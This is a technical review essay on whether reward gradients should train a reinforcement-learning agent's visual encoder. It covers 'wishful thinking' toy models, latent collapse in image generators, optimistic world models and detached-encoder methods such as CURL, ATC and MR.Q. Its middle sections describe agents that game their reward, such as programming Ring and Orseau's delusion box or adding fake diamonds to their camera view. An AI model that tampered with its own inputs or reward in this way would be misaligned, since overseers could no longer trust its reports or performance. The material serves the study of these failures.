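Suppose half of all report cards show an A ($x = 1$) and half show a C ($x = 0$). An encoder with an adjustable weight $b$ outputs the probability that a card shows an A:

$$p = \sigma(2x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward is simply $p$.

| | $b = -1$ | $b = 4$ |
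|---|---|---|
| Output for an A | 0.73 | 0.998 |
| Output for a C | 0.27 | 0.982 |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The derivative of the reward with respect to $b$ is $p(1-p)$, which is positive for every card, so training that follows this gradient keeps raising $b$, though ever more slowly. By the time $b$ reaches 4, the average reward has nearly doubled, no grade has changed, and the outputs for the two grades differ by less than 0.02.

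The encoder's output still contains the information, and a later network could learn to amplify that small difference. But anything that uses the output as it is will be wrong about nearly every C, and a little noise would hide the difference.

The distortion also makes the policy worse, because it removes most of the incentive to study. Suppose studying raises the chance of an A from 50% to 90%. Studying then adds 0.18 to the expected reward at $b = -1$, but only 0.006 at $b = 4$.

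If a stop-gradient keeps the reward from changing $b$, the agent can raise its reward only by acting, for instance by studying. But to prevent wishful thinking, the block has to protect every weight that helps turn the image into a reward. Suppose $b$ belonged to a small trainable head that took the latent of a detached encoder as input, and the reward were computed from the head's output. The latent would stay accurate, but training on the reward would still move $b$ to 4.

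### Predicting reward and maximising it

Predicting reward and maximising it both produce task-loss gradients, but these gradients behave very differently. Suppose a school pays 1 for an A and 0 for a C, and the same encoder has to predict the payment $g$. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities, each card shifts $b$ by an amount proportional to $g - p$.

At $b = -1$, an A pushes $b$ up by 0.27 and a C pushes it down by 0.27, so on average $b$ does not change. At $b = 4$, an A pushes it up by only 0.002, while a C pushes it down by 0.98. The prediction loss thus undoes the change that reward maximisation produces. It also increases the weight on $x$, which starts at 2, and so drives the outputs for the two grades further apart. A reward-prediction loss can still make an encoder represent only what predicts reward, but it penalises false good news as well as false bad news.

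The value loss of an Atari agent is a prediction loss, because its target includes the reward the agent actually received. The policy-gradient rule maximises reward but never differentiates it, so it changes the encoder only in ways that make well-rewarded actions more likely. If the agent's reading of the card counted as one of its actions, the rule would produce wishful thinking, because training would reinforce the reading "A" whenever reward followed.

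Methods that differentiate through a learned estimate of reward are riskier. Some actor-critic agents train the actor by gradient ascent on the critic's estimate $Q(z, a)$. If that gradient also reached the encoder through $z$, it would train the encoder to produce latents that the critic scores highly, whatever the image showed. The critic's own loss would counteract this as long as the agent kept receiving real rewards. Agents that train inside a world model on predicted rewards could have the same problem, which the Dreamer agents avoid by holding the world model fixed while the policy learns.

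### Would the world correct the mistake?

A commenter under Byrnes's post objected that wishful thinking sounds like a broken implementation of reinforcement learning, since DeepMind's Atari agent trained every layer on reward and worked well. Byrnes replied that the Atari score comes from the game emulator, which is outside the agent. An encoder that made every frame look like a win would not raise the score.

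The commenter answered that an internal reward changes nothing. In the commenter's view, an agent rewarded for an A+ will send back an update that makes its perception better at reading report cards, because reading them well helps it to predict and obtain the reward. This is true of the gradient for predicting reward but not of the gradient for maximising an internal reward, as the movement of $b$ shows. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the two gradients as the same.

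Scott Alexander brought a version of the argument to a wider audience in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Recognising a lion feels bad, so a visual cortex trained on how good you feel would learn not to recognise lions. Alexander concluded that the brain must have "behavioral" regions, which learn from this kind of reward, and "epistemic" ones, which mostly don't.

Several readers, quoted by Alexander in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, replied that being eaten is far worse than being frightened, so total reward would favour seeing the lion. Alexander answered with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and misreading the arrow has no later consequences. Yet investors don't start to see red arrows as green, so something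 other than consequences must keep their vision accurate.

Alexander allowed that something other than a barrier against reward might protect the visual cortex. The cortex might learn from reward only at the level of broad principles, so that any change big enough to flip the arrow would damage vision in other ways. That would also give some protection to the early layers of a large artificial encoder, which process every kind of object. Layers close to the output would get less protection because fewer things depend on them. In the toy case, $b$ has no other function, so nothing prevents reward from changing it.

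Another reader argued that reinforcement learning compares actions within a given situation. When a lion is present, running is better than staying, and failing to see the lion doesn't make it go away. But an agent can't observe its situation directly, so it has to rely on its beliefs. The reader accepted that the comparison is sound only if those beliefs are roughly Bayesian, meaning that the agent updates them correctly on the evidence. The dispute is about whether they stay that way when the agent is trained on reward.

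Byrnes also replied that when an Atari agent mistakes a snake pit for solid ground, it dies, scores badly and starts again with slightly corrected weights. Training in episodes can therefore remove delusions that would kill an agent with only one life before it could learn from them. This seems right for mistakes that lower the score, but it gives no protection against other mistakes, and it relies on an external score. If the reward were $p$ and each episode lasted the same time whatever the agent believed, restarting would not stop $b$ from rising.

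### Reward signals in the visual cortex

Byrnes first made this argument about brains. It predicts that reward should not directly train the early stages of vision, so Byrnes was startled to read a 2016 review that cited reward signals in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see.

In one of the experiments, as Byrnes describes it, macaques had to look at a dot whose colour determined the size of their reward, and the reward affected neural activity in their primary visual cortex. In another, thirsty rats learned that a certain number of licks would bring a drop of water, and their visual cortex showed a burst of activity when they expected the water. When the experimenters changed the number of licks, the burst moved to the new time, unless a toxin had blocked the chemical messenger acetylcholine in that part of the brain.

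Byrnes attributes both results to attention. Animals attend more closely to things that matter to them, and attention changes activity all over the cortex. The macaque study gives some support, because the effect of reward appeared about as quickly as the effect of attention and was strong in the same neurons. In this view, acetylcholine controls how fast the cortex learns without specifying what it should learn. Another study found that acetylcholine surges after both punishment and reward, so it could hardly signal which of the two had occurred. Reward would then shape vision only indirectly, by directing attention and so determining what the visual system learns most about.

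Byrnes calls this a "quick-and-dirty" reading of the papers, and it doesn't rule out a small direct effect. Attention and reward rise together in these experiments, so their effects are hard to separate.

Byrnes also makes an exception for the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that helps to recognise objects and does seem to receive a reward-like signal. In a comment that Alexander reprinted, Byrnes suggests that this signal responds to anything scary or exciting, so noticing a lion counts as a success. Training on such a signal might cause false alarms, but it would not teach the visual system to see good news everywhere. Reward signals do reach the visual system, but none of this evidence shows that they train it to see what is pleasant.

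### Image generators that make their own task easier

Clearer demonstrations come from image generation, where no reward is involved but an encoder can still make a loss smaller by changing what the loss measures. In latent diffusion, an encoder compresses each image into a latent $z$, a generator learns to remove noise from latents, and a decoder turns the cleaned latents back into images. During training, the generator receives a mixture of latent and random noise $\epsilon$,

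$$z_t = (1-t)z + t\epsilon$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). It has to predict $\epsilon - z$, and its loss is the squared error. The usual practice is to train the encoder and decoder first and then freeze them.

If the generator's loss also trains the encoder, the encoder can lower that loss by making the latents trivial. Suppose it gives every image the same latent $c$. The generator can then recover the noise exactly, as $\epsilon = (z_t - (1-t)c)/t$, and its loss falls to zero even though the latents contain no information about the images.

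Partial shrinkage also lowers the loss. If each latent is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the lowest possible loss at $t = \tfrac12$ is $4s^2/(1+s^2)$. This is 2 when $s = 1$ and about 0.04 when $s = 0.1$. Shrinking the latents tenfold therefore cuts the loss to about a fiftieth without making the generator any better at producing images.

*SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It scored the generated images by FID, the distance between their statistics and those of real photographs, so lower is better. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

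| Setup | Generator's loss blocked from the encoder | Generator's loss also trains the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and generator trained together | 14.21 | 33.95 |
| Extra loss on decoded images | 11.65 | 5.79 |
| Improved architecture | 7.52 | 3.66 |
| Alignment with a pretrained vision model | 3.47 | 1.69 |

In the top row, letting the gradient through more than doubled the FID. Training the encoder first, which is the usual method, gave an FID of 13.02. The coupled encoder's latents had bunched into a few narrow peaks. The generator's error was almost zero on the latents but still large on the decoded images. Similarly, the report-card agent's reward was nearly perfect but the grades were not.

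The coupled encoder collapsed even though it also had an ordinary reconstruction loss throughout, so adding a label-free loss beside the harmful one was not enough. The fix was to decode the generator's own estimate of the clean latent and compare the result with the original image. Shrunken latents do badly on this test because the noise hides the differences between images, so the estimate decodes to the wrong image.

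Blocking the gradient was a good remedy for the collapse, but tying the loss to the real image worked better. With that change, the coupled system beat the detached one in every comparison. A simple probe could also identify the objects in the images more accurately from the coupled encoder's latents. Zhang and colleagues then froze this encoder and trained a new generator on it from scratch. The new generator reached an FID of 1.73, almost the same as the original's 1.69, so the benefit came from the latents themselves and not from the two networks adapting to each other.

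The placement of the stop-gradient also matters. In the generator's loss, the latent appears both in the target, $\epsilon - z$, and in the noisy input, $z_t$. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Diffusion As Self-Distillation*, trained all the parts as one network and saw the latents collapse almost to a single point. They traced part of this collapse to a term in the loss that grows with the spread of the latents. A stop-gradient on the target removed that term but only slowed the collapse, because the gradient still flowed through the input. Training became stable when they kept the stop-gradient and also had the generator predict the clean latent, which leaves the noise out of the prediction.

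*Cola2* (2026), a paper on a language model that generates text from compressed latents, calls the same danger "latent hacking". The model's word-prediction loss trains the encoder, since the latents exist to produce words. The paper considers the diffusion-style loss risky because that loss measures how easily a generator can fit the latents, not how well they represent the text. It adds that the two gradients can conflict but that collapse isn't guaranteed.

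These results refine the distinction between prediction and maximisation. The generator's loss is a prediction loss, but the encoder produces the target. Prediction keeps an encoder's representation faithful to its input only if the encoder does not control the target, as with an emulator's score.

### World models that expect good luck

An agent whose world model is trained by reward is a closer match to Byrnes's argument. World models normally learn to predict what will happen next as accurately as possible. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) instead trained the model and the policy on one shared objective, to increase the return, which is the total reward of a run. A second term penalised the model for unrealistic predictions. They estimated this penalty with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from those the model predicted.

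They proved that the best model under this objective is deliberately wrong whenever chance plays a part. If $p(\tau)$ is the true probability of a sequence of events $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ is its return, the model learns

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')R(\tau')}$$

For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and have returns of 1 and 3. The model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. It exaggerates the chance of the better outcome, but the realism penalty keeps the probability of an impossible outcome at zero.

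The experiments showed this optimism. In a grid world where random noise pushed the agent equally often in every direction, the learned model predicted that the noise would push the agent towards the goal. In a simulated puck-pushing task with a robot arm, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the gripper before the arm had touched it. That can't happen, so the limit on optimism did not hold exactly in practice. Eysenbach and colleagues attributed this to the network's limited capacity, which makes predictable physics look partly random.

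They regard the optimism as useful because it encourages exploration. In the grid world, their agent learned faster than one that had the true dynamics. Reusing the optimistic model for other tasks did not slow learning on dissimilar tasks and could speed it up on difficult, similar ones. This is evidence that a reward gradient biases a model towards predicting good outcomes, and that a small bias can be harmless when something else keeps the model realistic. However, this evidence concerns predictions about the future, not an encoder's description of the current image.

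Training a model only for accuracy didn't entirely avoid the problem. On a drawer-opening task, the comparison agent used such a model, and the agent's value estimates became very large. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that its policy had found situations in which the model's predictions were mistakenly favourable. Although the model received no reward gradients, the policy could exploit the model's errors by choosing where to go.

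### Actions that deceive the agent's own sensors

An agent can also raise its reward by tampering with what it sees, even if its encoder has no flaw. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that the box uses to alter the observation. The paper's agents are idealised and always choose the best action given what they know, so they have no encoder to train and no gradient to block.

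An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. It will do this once it believes the box exists with probability above $1/(2 - \bar r)$, if not sooner, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without using the box. The report-card agent's average reward was 0.5, so its threshold is two thirds.

An agent that chooses its actions to predict its observations correctly also uses the box, because it can feed itself a perfectly predictable sequence. A prediction objective can therefore protect perception when it trains only the encoder, but corrupt it when it also selects the actions. Of the four types of agent that Ring and Orseau considered, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it makes up.

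In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the inputs of a reward function from tampering with the function itself. They illustrate input tampering with an agent that earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, as if taping a small picture to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal area. A perfectly accurate encoder would pass on the fake diamonds because they are in the image.

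The table shows which ways of gaining unearned reward a stop-gradient can prevent, provided it covers every weight between the image and the reward.

| How reward rises | Example | Prevented by blocking the gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Training shifts the output of perception | $b$ rises from $-1$ to 4 | Yes |
| An action alters what the sensors receive | Fake diamonds on the lens | No |
| An action rewrites the reward function | A game bug that lets the player run code | No |
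| An action avoids bad news | Leaving a tax letter unopened | No |
| An action leads to latents that the reward function misreads | A failure that the function scores as a success | No |

Blocking the gradient may still help indirectly with fake inputs. One remedy that Everitt and colleagues analyse is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the diamond example, an agent that learns to predict its future observations has reason to remember where the real diamonds are, since it can later clear the fakes from its view. A reward based on those beliefs could ignore the fakes.

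But a belief-based reward is the kind of internal reward that Byrnes warns about. The two positions are compatible if the beliefs come from prediction alone. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans as if it will keep its current model has no incentive to influence future versions of it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their proof is about the agent's incentives, so it doesn't cover a training rule that sends reward gradients directly into the model. A stop-gradient is one way to block those gradients.

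Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and a model that keeps learning may change how it encodes them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a 90% belief in the first of two possibilities, which one model might encode as (0.9, 0.1) and a later one as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A detached encoder that keeps learning could cause the same problem for any reward computed from its latents.

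## How can an encoder learn without reward while the policy is learning?

An encoder that receives no task gradient needs another training signal, and its training images depend on what the half-trained policy does. In agents without a world model, researchers have mostly used two label-free objectives, reconstruction and contrastive learning. *Oracle-Guided Masked Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Policies* (2025) still sorts the self-supervised losses of visual reinforcement learning into these two groups.

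### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

Reconstruction usually means training an autoencoder. In a popular variant, the variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a distribution over latents for each image, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps these distributions close to one standard distribution. Reconstruction forces the encoder to give different images different latents, since one latent can't decode into two different pictures. It also makes the encoder use capacity on every pixel, relevant or not.

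Contrastive learning needs no decoder. It uses pairs of related observations, such as two crops of the same frame. Given one member of a pair, called the anchor, the encoder has to identify its partner among candidates that include observations from other pairs, called negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, scores each candidate's similarity to the anchor, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, and takes minus the logarithm of the partner's probability. If the partner scores 2 and two negatives score 0, the partner's probability is 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would score all three candidates equally, for a loss of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

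### Why predicting one's own latents can collapse

A simpler objective drops the negatives and only requires one latent to predict its partner, such as the latent of the next frame. As with the image generators, this is risky because the encoder determines its own target.

Suppose the observation 1 is followed half the time by 0 and half the time by 1. The encoder multiplies each observation by $w$, and a predictor multiplies the current latent by 0.5, which is the best it can do. The prediction is $0.5w$ and the next latent is either 0 or $w$, so the prediction always misses by $w/2$ and the loss is $w^2/8$. Gradient descent can lower this loss by shrinking $w$, and will do so until $w$ is zero. Every latent is then 0, so the predictions are perfect but useless because the latents contain no information about the observations.

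With a stop-gradient on the target, the gradient counts only the effect of $w$ on the prediction. It lowers $w$ in proportion to $0.25w$ when the next observation is 0 and raises it by the same amount when the next observation is 1, so $w$ doesn't change on average. The stop-gradient therefore removes the average tendency towards collapse, but collapse is still possible because the collapsed solution still has zero loss.

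A second remedy computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. After each update, the copy's weights $\bar\theta$ move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\tau)\bar\theta + \tau\theta$$

With $\tau = 0.01$, the copy covers about 63% of the distance to a fixed $\theta$ in 100 updates, so the target changes much more slowly than the prediction. According to Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, contrastive learning methods first used this slow encoder for a different reason, to reuse negatives from earlier batches before their latents went out of date.

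Negatives are the third remedy and the only one that penalises collapse directly, as the loss of 1.10 in the example shows.

Li, Shang and colleagues compared BYOL and SimSiam, two methods without negatives, in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (2022). Both methods put a stop-gradient on the target, but only BYOL uses a slow encoder. The same reinforcement-learning agent scored 449 on a simulated walking task with BYOL and 34 with SimSiam. An agent with no added loss and no image augmentation scored 100. Collapse would explain SimSiam's low score, but the score alone doesn't prove that collapse occurred.

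### Blocking only the actor's gradient

The best-known partial block is in SAC+AE, the agent from *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*. Yarats, Zhang and their co-authors started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages the policy to stay somewhat random. SAC scored 974 on a simulated walker when given the walker's true positions and velocities, but 33 when given only images.

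In the first experiment, no gradient from the actor or critic reached the encoder. A variational autoencoder learned from images that a random policy had collected, and the actor and critic then learned from its latents. The agent did better the more often the autoencoder was updated, but even with an update after every policy update, it did worse than an agent given the true state. In the second experiment, the actor, the critic and the autoencoder all trained the encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than when the actor and critic gradients were blocked.

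They traced the instability partly to the noise that the variational autoencoder adds to its latents, since lowering $\beta$ helped, and partly to the actor's gradient. Blocking that gradient while leaving the critic's connected improved results considerably.

The stated reason is that the actor's loss contains the critic. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and both use the same encoder. An update that changes the encoder to reduce the actor's loss therefore also changes the critic's estimates, which are what the actor is trained to maximize. Through the same path, the actor's loss could train the encoder to produce latents that the critic overrates.

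They also argue that the critic's gradient is enough to make the latent useful for the task. SAC trains its policy to choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the critic's estimate of that action's value and $\alpha$ sets the amount of randomness. $Q$ therefore already contains everything the policy needs. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, two actions valued at 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73.

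This argument requires a critic that rates individual actions, but PPO's critic rates only situations. It can therefore be accurate without indicating which action is best. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* gave PPO and two related algorithms separate actor and critic encoders, and found that the encoders specialised. In such agents, an encoder trained only by the critic may lack something the actor needs.

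The final SAC+AE agent replaced the variational autoencoder with a plain one that adds no noise. A linear probe recovered a simulated cheetah's joint positions and velocities more easily from this agent's latents than from those of SAC trained on images without reconstruction. Yarats and co-authors conclude that joint training beats separate training, but their fully separated agents used the variational autoencoder, unlike their final agent. The evidence for blocking the actor's gradient is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the critic's gradient through.

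Cheng, Shen and Tao (2021) also used this design for imitation learning in *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Visual Inputs*. They trained a discriminator network to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewarded the agent for behaviour the discriminator could not tell apart from the expert's. Only the critic's gradient trained the agent's encoder, and the discriminator had its own encoder.

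### CURL, and a first attempt at detaching

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) replaced reconstruction with a contrastive loss. It takes two random 84-by-84-pixel crops from a stack of consecutive 100-by-100-pixel frames and trains the encoder to match them. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes one of the crops. In the standard version, the critic's gradient also trains the encoder.

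Srinivas and colleagues also tested a version in which the critic's gradient stopped before the convolutional layers. The detached agent still learned a near-optimal policy on many of their simulated control tasks. The major exception was Cheetah Run, where it did clearly worse. Controlling the cheetah depends on coordinating moving joints, and even a network trained with labels made larger errors predicting the cheetah's state from images than predicting the states of easier bodies. Matching two crops of the same moment may not have taught the encoder enough about the joints' motion.

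### Augmented Temporal Contrast

Stooke and colleagues changed the objective so that the encoder has to match an observation with one from the near future. Their objective, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), has five steps.

1. Augment: shift each image at random by up to four pixels in each direction.
2. Encode: a convolutional encoder $f_\theta$ turns the observation $o_t$ into the latent $z_t$. The agent shares only this part.
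3. Compress: a linear layer turns $z_t$ into a short code $c_t$, with 128 numbers in the simulated control tasks and 256 in Atari.
4. Predict: a small network $h_\psi$ adds a correction to the code, giving $p_t = c_t + h_\psi(c_t)$, a prediction of the code $k$ steps later. The gap $k$ is 1 in the control tasks and 3 in Atari.
5. Match: slow copies of the encoder and the linear layer turn the later observation $o_{t+k}$ into a target code $\bar c_{t+k}$, which the prediction has to pick out of the batch.

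The score for a pairing is $l_{i,j+} = p_i W \bar c_{j+}$, where $W$ is a learned matrix and $j+$ denotes the observation $k$ steps after observation $j$. The loss is InfoNCE over the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ATC}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\log \frac{\exp l_{i,i+}}{\sum_j \exp l_{i,j+}}\right]$$

Each observation's true successor serves as a negative example for every other observation in the batch. In Atari, with 512 observations in a batch, random guessing gives a loss of about 6.24. The formula includes no actions or rewards.

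Training alternates between the policy and the encoder. The agent acts and stores its observations, the reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy with a stop-gradient at the encoder's output, and ATC then updates the encoder on the stored observations. In the control tasks, the layers still trained on reward include one that compresses the convolutional output into 50 numbers, so reward still has some influence over which features the policy uses.

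### How well the detached encoder works

Stooke and colleagues compared this agent with end-to-end training on the DMControl (simulated bodies to control), DMLab (first-person 3D environments) and Atari benchmarks.

| Test | Detached encoder compared with end-to-end training |
|---|---|
| Six DMControl tasks | Equal or better in all six |
| DMLab, finding a goal in a maze | Slightly worse at first, better with reward-weighted replay |
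| DMLab, laser tag | Better |
| Eight Atari games | As good in five, worse in three, especially Breakout and Space Invaders |

The detached agent's clearest gain in DMControl was on a version of the pole-balancing task that gives reward only once the pole is upright, where it learned much faster. On Cheetah Run, where CURL had failed, it reached parity only when the encoder received two updates for every policy update. The laser-tag gain also reflects sparse reward, since opponents are often in view long before the agent scores a hit. The maze result needed a replay scheme that showed the encoder more of the rewarding moments, so reward still influenced the encoder through its training data, although no reward gradient reached it.

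In Atari, training the encoder with the reward gradient as well as the ATC loss improved results in Breakout, Space Invaders and other games. Results also improved in several games, including Space Invaders, when ATC first trained the encoder on 100,000 steps of random play and the reward gradient alone trained it after that.

In Breakout, the choice of negatives affected which part of the image the encoder responded to. A poorly performing encoder responded mostly to the paddle, whereas the end-to-end encoder responded to the area near the ball. Stooke and colleagues then filled each batch with short runs of consecutive frames, so that the encoder had to distinguish each frame from those just before and after it. Together with random shifts, this moved the encoder's focus to the ball. The change made no difference in the other Atari games they tested.

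The ATC loss can produce good features for Breakout. When Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder on recordings of partly trained agents and then froze it, an agent using its features matched end-to-end training. The online agent's trouble may therefore have come from the images it produced early in training, or from latents that kept changing while the policy was learning. However, the recorded agents had been trained with reward, so reward still indirectly affected which images the encoder learned from.

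The loss was a poor guide to the encoder's quality. Most encoders trained on recordings picked the right partner more than 90% of the time, but this accuracy was not strongly related to the agent's later performance. Random shifts often lowered the accuracy but raised the agent's score. A probe may be more informative. On a pole-balancing task, Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict the true state from the latents of several kinds of agent, and its error correlated at −0.63 with the agents' scores.

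One encoder can also serve several tasks. Stooke and colleagues trained an encoder on four DMControl environments and reused it, frozen, in four others. Three of the bodies in the new environments (a hopper, a pendulum and a finger that spins an object) were absent from the training environments. Reuse helped most on tasks with sparse rewards. In Atari, training one encoder on all eight games lowered scores in three of them compared with separate encoders. Doubling the number of filters in each layer recovered part of the drop, so limited capacity was part of the problem. When they trained an encoder on seven games and tested it on the eighth, scores in most games were lower than with an encoder trained on that game, but much higher than with random weights.

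### Does image augmentation do the same job?

CURL and ATC both alter their images at random. Soon after CURL appeared, RAD and DrQ showed that such alterations could work without a contrastive loss. RAD trains an ordinary agent on altered images, and DrQ also averages the value estimates over differently shifted copies. Both beat CURL's published results on DMControl and Atari.

Li and colleagues tested the objection by adding a range of self-supervised losses to SAC and training each agent for 100,000 steps on six DMControl tasks, with ten random seeds. An agent's relative score is the number of standard deviations it lies above the average of all agents on each task, summed over the six tasks.

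| Agent | Relative score |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, no added loss | −8.87 |
| Random crops plus reconstruction | 0.57 |
| Random crops only | 0.99 |
| Random crops plus CURL's contrastive loss | 1.13 |
| Random crops plus reward prediction | 3.83 |
| Random crops plus DINO | 3.96 |
| RAD | 5.31 |
| Best weighted mixture of losses | 5.50 |
| DrQ | 6.03 |

Augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. Of the 19 agents with added losses, 11 did no better than the agent with random crops alone. The best single loss was DINO, which trains the encoder to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself across different crops, but it scored below RAD. An evolutionary search over mixtures of losses found one that scored slightly above RAD but below DrQ. When a real robot arm had to reach for a cube, no agent learned an effective policy without augmentation, and random crops alone beat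 CURL. In Atari, however, augmentation lowered the overall score, and reconstruction was the only added loss that clearly helped.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for imitation. They trained policies to copy demonstrations in ten tasks, using each of five representation losses either before or during imitation. On average the losses beat plain imitation, but well-tuned augmentation helped as much. In a reaching task, plain imitation scored 452 and imitation with augmentation scored 874, while agents pretrained with the losses scored between 774 and 907. In the finger-spinning task, however, augmentation lowered the score from 940 to 730, probably because rotating the image looks the same as rotating the finger, whose angle determines the right action.

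These studies are strong evidence that an added label-free loss helps little when rewards or demonstrations are plentiful. They are weaker evidence about blocking, because the task loss also trained the encoder in all their agents. Li and colleagues tried training the encoder without reward first, but they then let the reward gradient adjust it. With the same total amount of data, this usually did worse than training on both losses together, except when the label-free loss was reconstruction.

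Augmentation also can't replace a label-free objective in a detached encoder, because shifting an image trains nothing unless a loss pushes the encoder to represent the shifted copies similarly. Replying to RAD and DrQ, Srinivas and colleagues conceded that both would probably do better where rewards are plentiful, but argued that only a reward-independent loss can learn features for many tasks or before any reward is available. The objection does change the standard of comparison, since a detached agent now has to match an end-to-end agent that also uses augmentation. Stooke and colleagues' DMControl results meet that standard, because their end-to-end agent trained on randomly shifted images. The detached encoder mostly matched that agent, with a clear advantage where rewards were sparse.

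### Detached encoders in 2025 and 2026

Recent model-free agents often block the critic's and the actor's gradients from reaching the encoder but train the encoder to predict reward. An influential example is MR.Q, from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the next latent and whether the episode has ended, over a short run of steps. The value function and the policy train separately on the encoder's output.

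The aim is a latent $z$, computed from the situation and the action together, from which the true value follows almost linearly. Suppose the reward is $a^\top z$ for some fixed list of weights $a$, and the expected next latent under the current policy is $Mz$ for some matrix $M$. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$Q = a^\top z + \gamma a^\top M z + \gamma^2 a^\top M^2 z + \dots = a^\top (I - \gamma M)^{-1} z$$

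so the value is linear in $z$ too. An encoder that makes both reward and the next latent easy to predict therefore also makes value easy to learn, without ever receiving the value loss. Real latents satisfy these conditions only roughly, so MR.Q still uses a nonlinear value network. The reward in this loss comes from the environment, which spares the encoder the moving targets of value learning.

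MR.Q's encoder, like MERLIN's, is only partly blocked, although *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its representation learning "decoupled". *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) trains an encoder on the same three kinds of prediction as MR.Q, and *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies MR.Q to agents that learn many tasks at once. Both choices are unsurprising given Li and colleagues' table, where reward prediction did far better than reconstruction or CURL's loss.

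*TD-JEPA* (2025) trains its encoders on experience without rewards, so there is no task gradient to block at that stage. The encoders learn by predicting future latents, with a stop-gradient on the target. These predictions depend on the policy, and the goal is an agent that can act on a new reward function without further training. By contrast, the fully detached agent in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) learns from rewards.

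Contrastive and self-predictive losses are also still used for visual control. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives its visual encoder a separate CURL update at regular intervals. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) combines a stop-gradient with a slow target encoder, splits the latent into two parts and passes only one to the policy. Its self-supervised losses favour features that stay the same when the image's style changes, so "task-relevant" in the title partly means "unaffected by style".

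Many robotics researchers don't train the encoder at all during reinforcement learning. *WireCraft* (2026) and *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) freeze a pretrained encoder while the policy trains. *WireCraft* calls learning visual features purely from reward "slow and wasteful".

Stooke and colleagues' experiments still seem to be the broadest direct comparison between end-to-end training and an encoder that keeps learning with all task gradients blocked. Their end-to-end agents are several years old, so matching them doesn't show that this kind of encoder can match a current agent such as MR.Q.

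## Which parts of a world model does reward train?

MR.Q and ATC train an encoder to predict a few steps ahead, but their policies learn only from steps the agent actually took. An agent with a full world model can predict long sequences of latents and train its policy on them, which is called learning in imagination. It has an encoder, a predictor of the next latent, a reward predictor, an actor and usually a critic. Its designer can pass or block the reward gradient at each of these parts separately.

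### Three parts trained one after another

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts of their 2018 agent in sequence. They first trained the encoder, as part of a variational autoencoder, on frames of random driving. They then trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to predict the next latent from past latents and actions. They trained the controller last. It is a single linear layer that maps the 32 numbers of the latent and 256 numbers of memory to three driving commands, so it has $(32+256)\times 3+3=867$ parameters.

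In a second task, dodging fireballs in the video game Doom, the controller learned entirely from the recurrent network's predictions and then played the real game. This required the recurrent network to also predict when the player would die. Because the score was the time survived, predicting death amounted to predicting reward. A task signal therefore trained the recurrent network, but still not the encoder.

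Training in sequence limits the encoder and the memory to learning from the data a random policy collects. If later stages of a game look different from the first, someone has to collect new data with a better policy and train everything again.

### Where each gradient goes in Dreamer

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which keeps updating all its parts on a growing store of the agent's own experience. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 after 5 million steps, while the best model-free agent in the comparison averaged 786 after 100 million.

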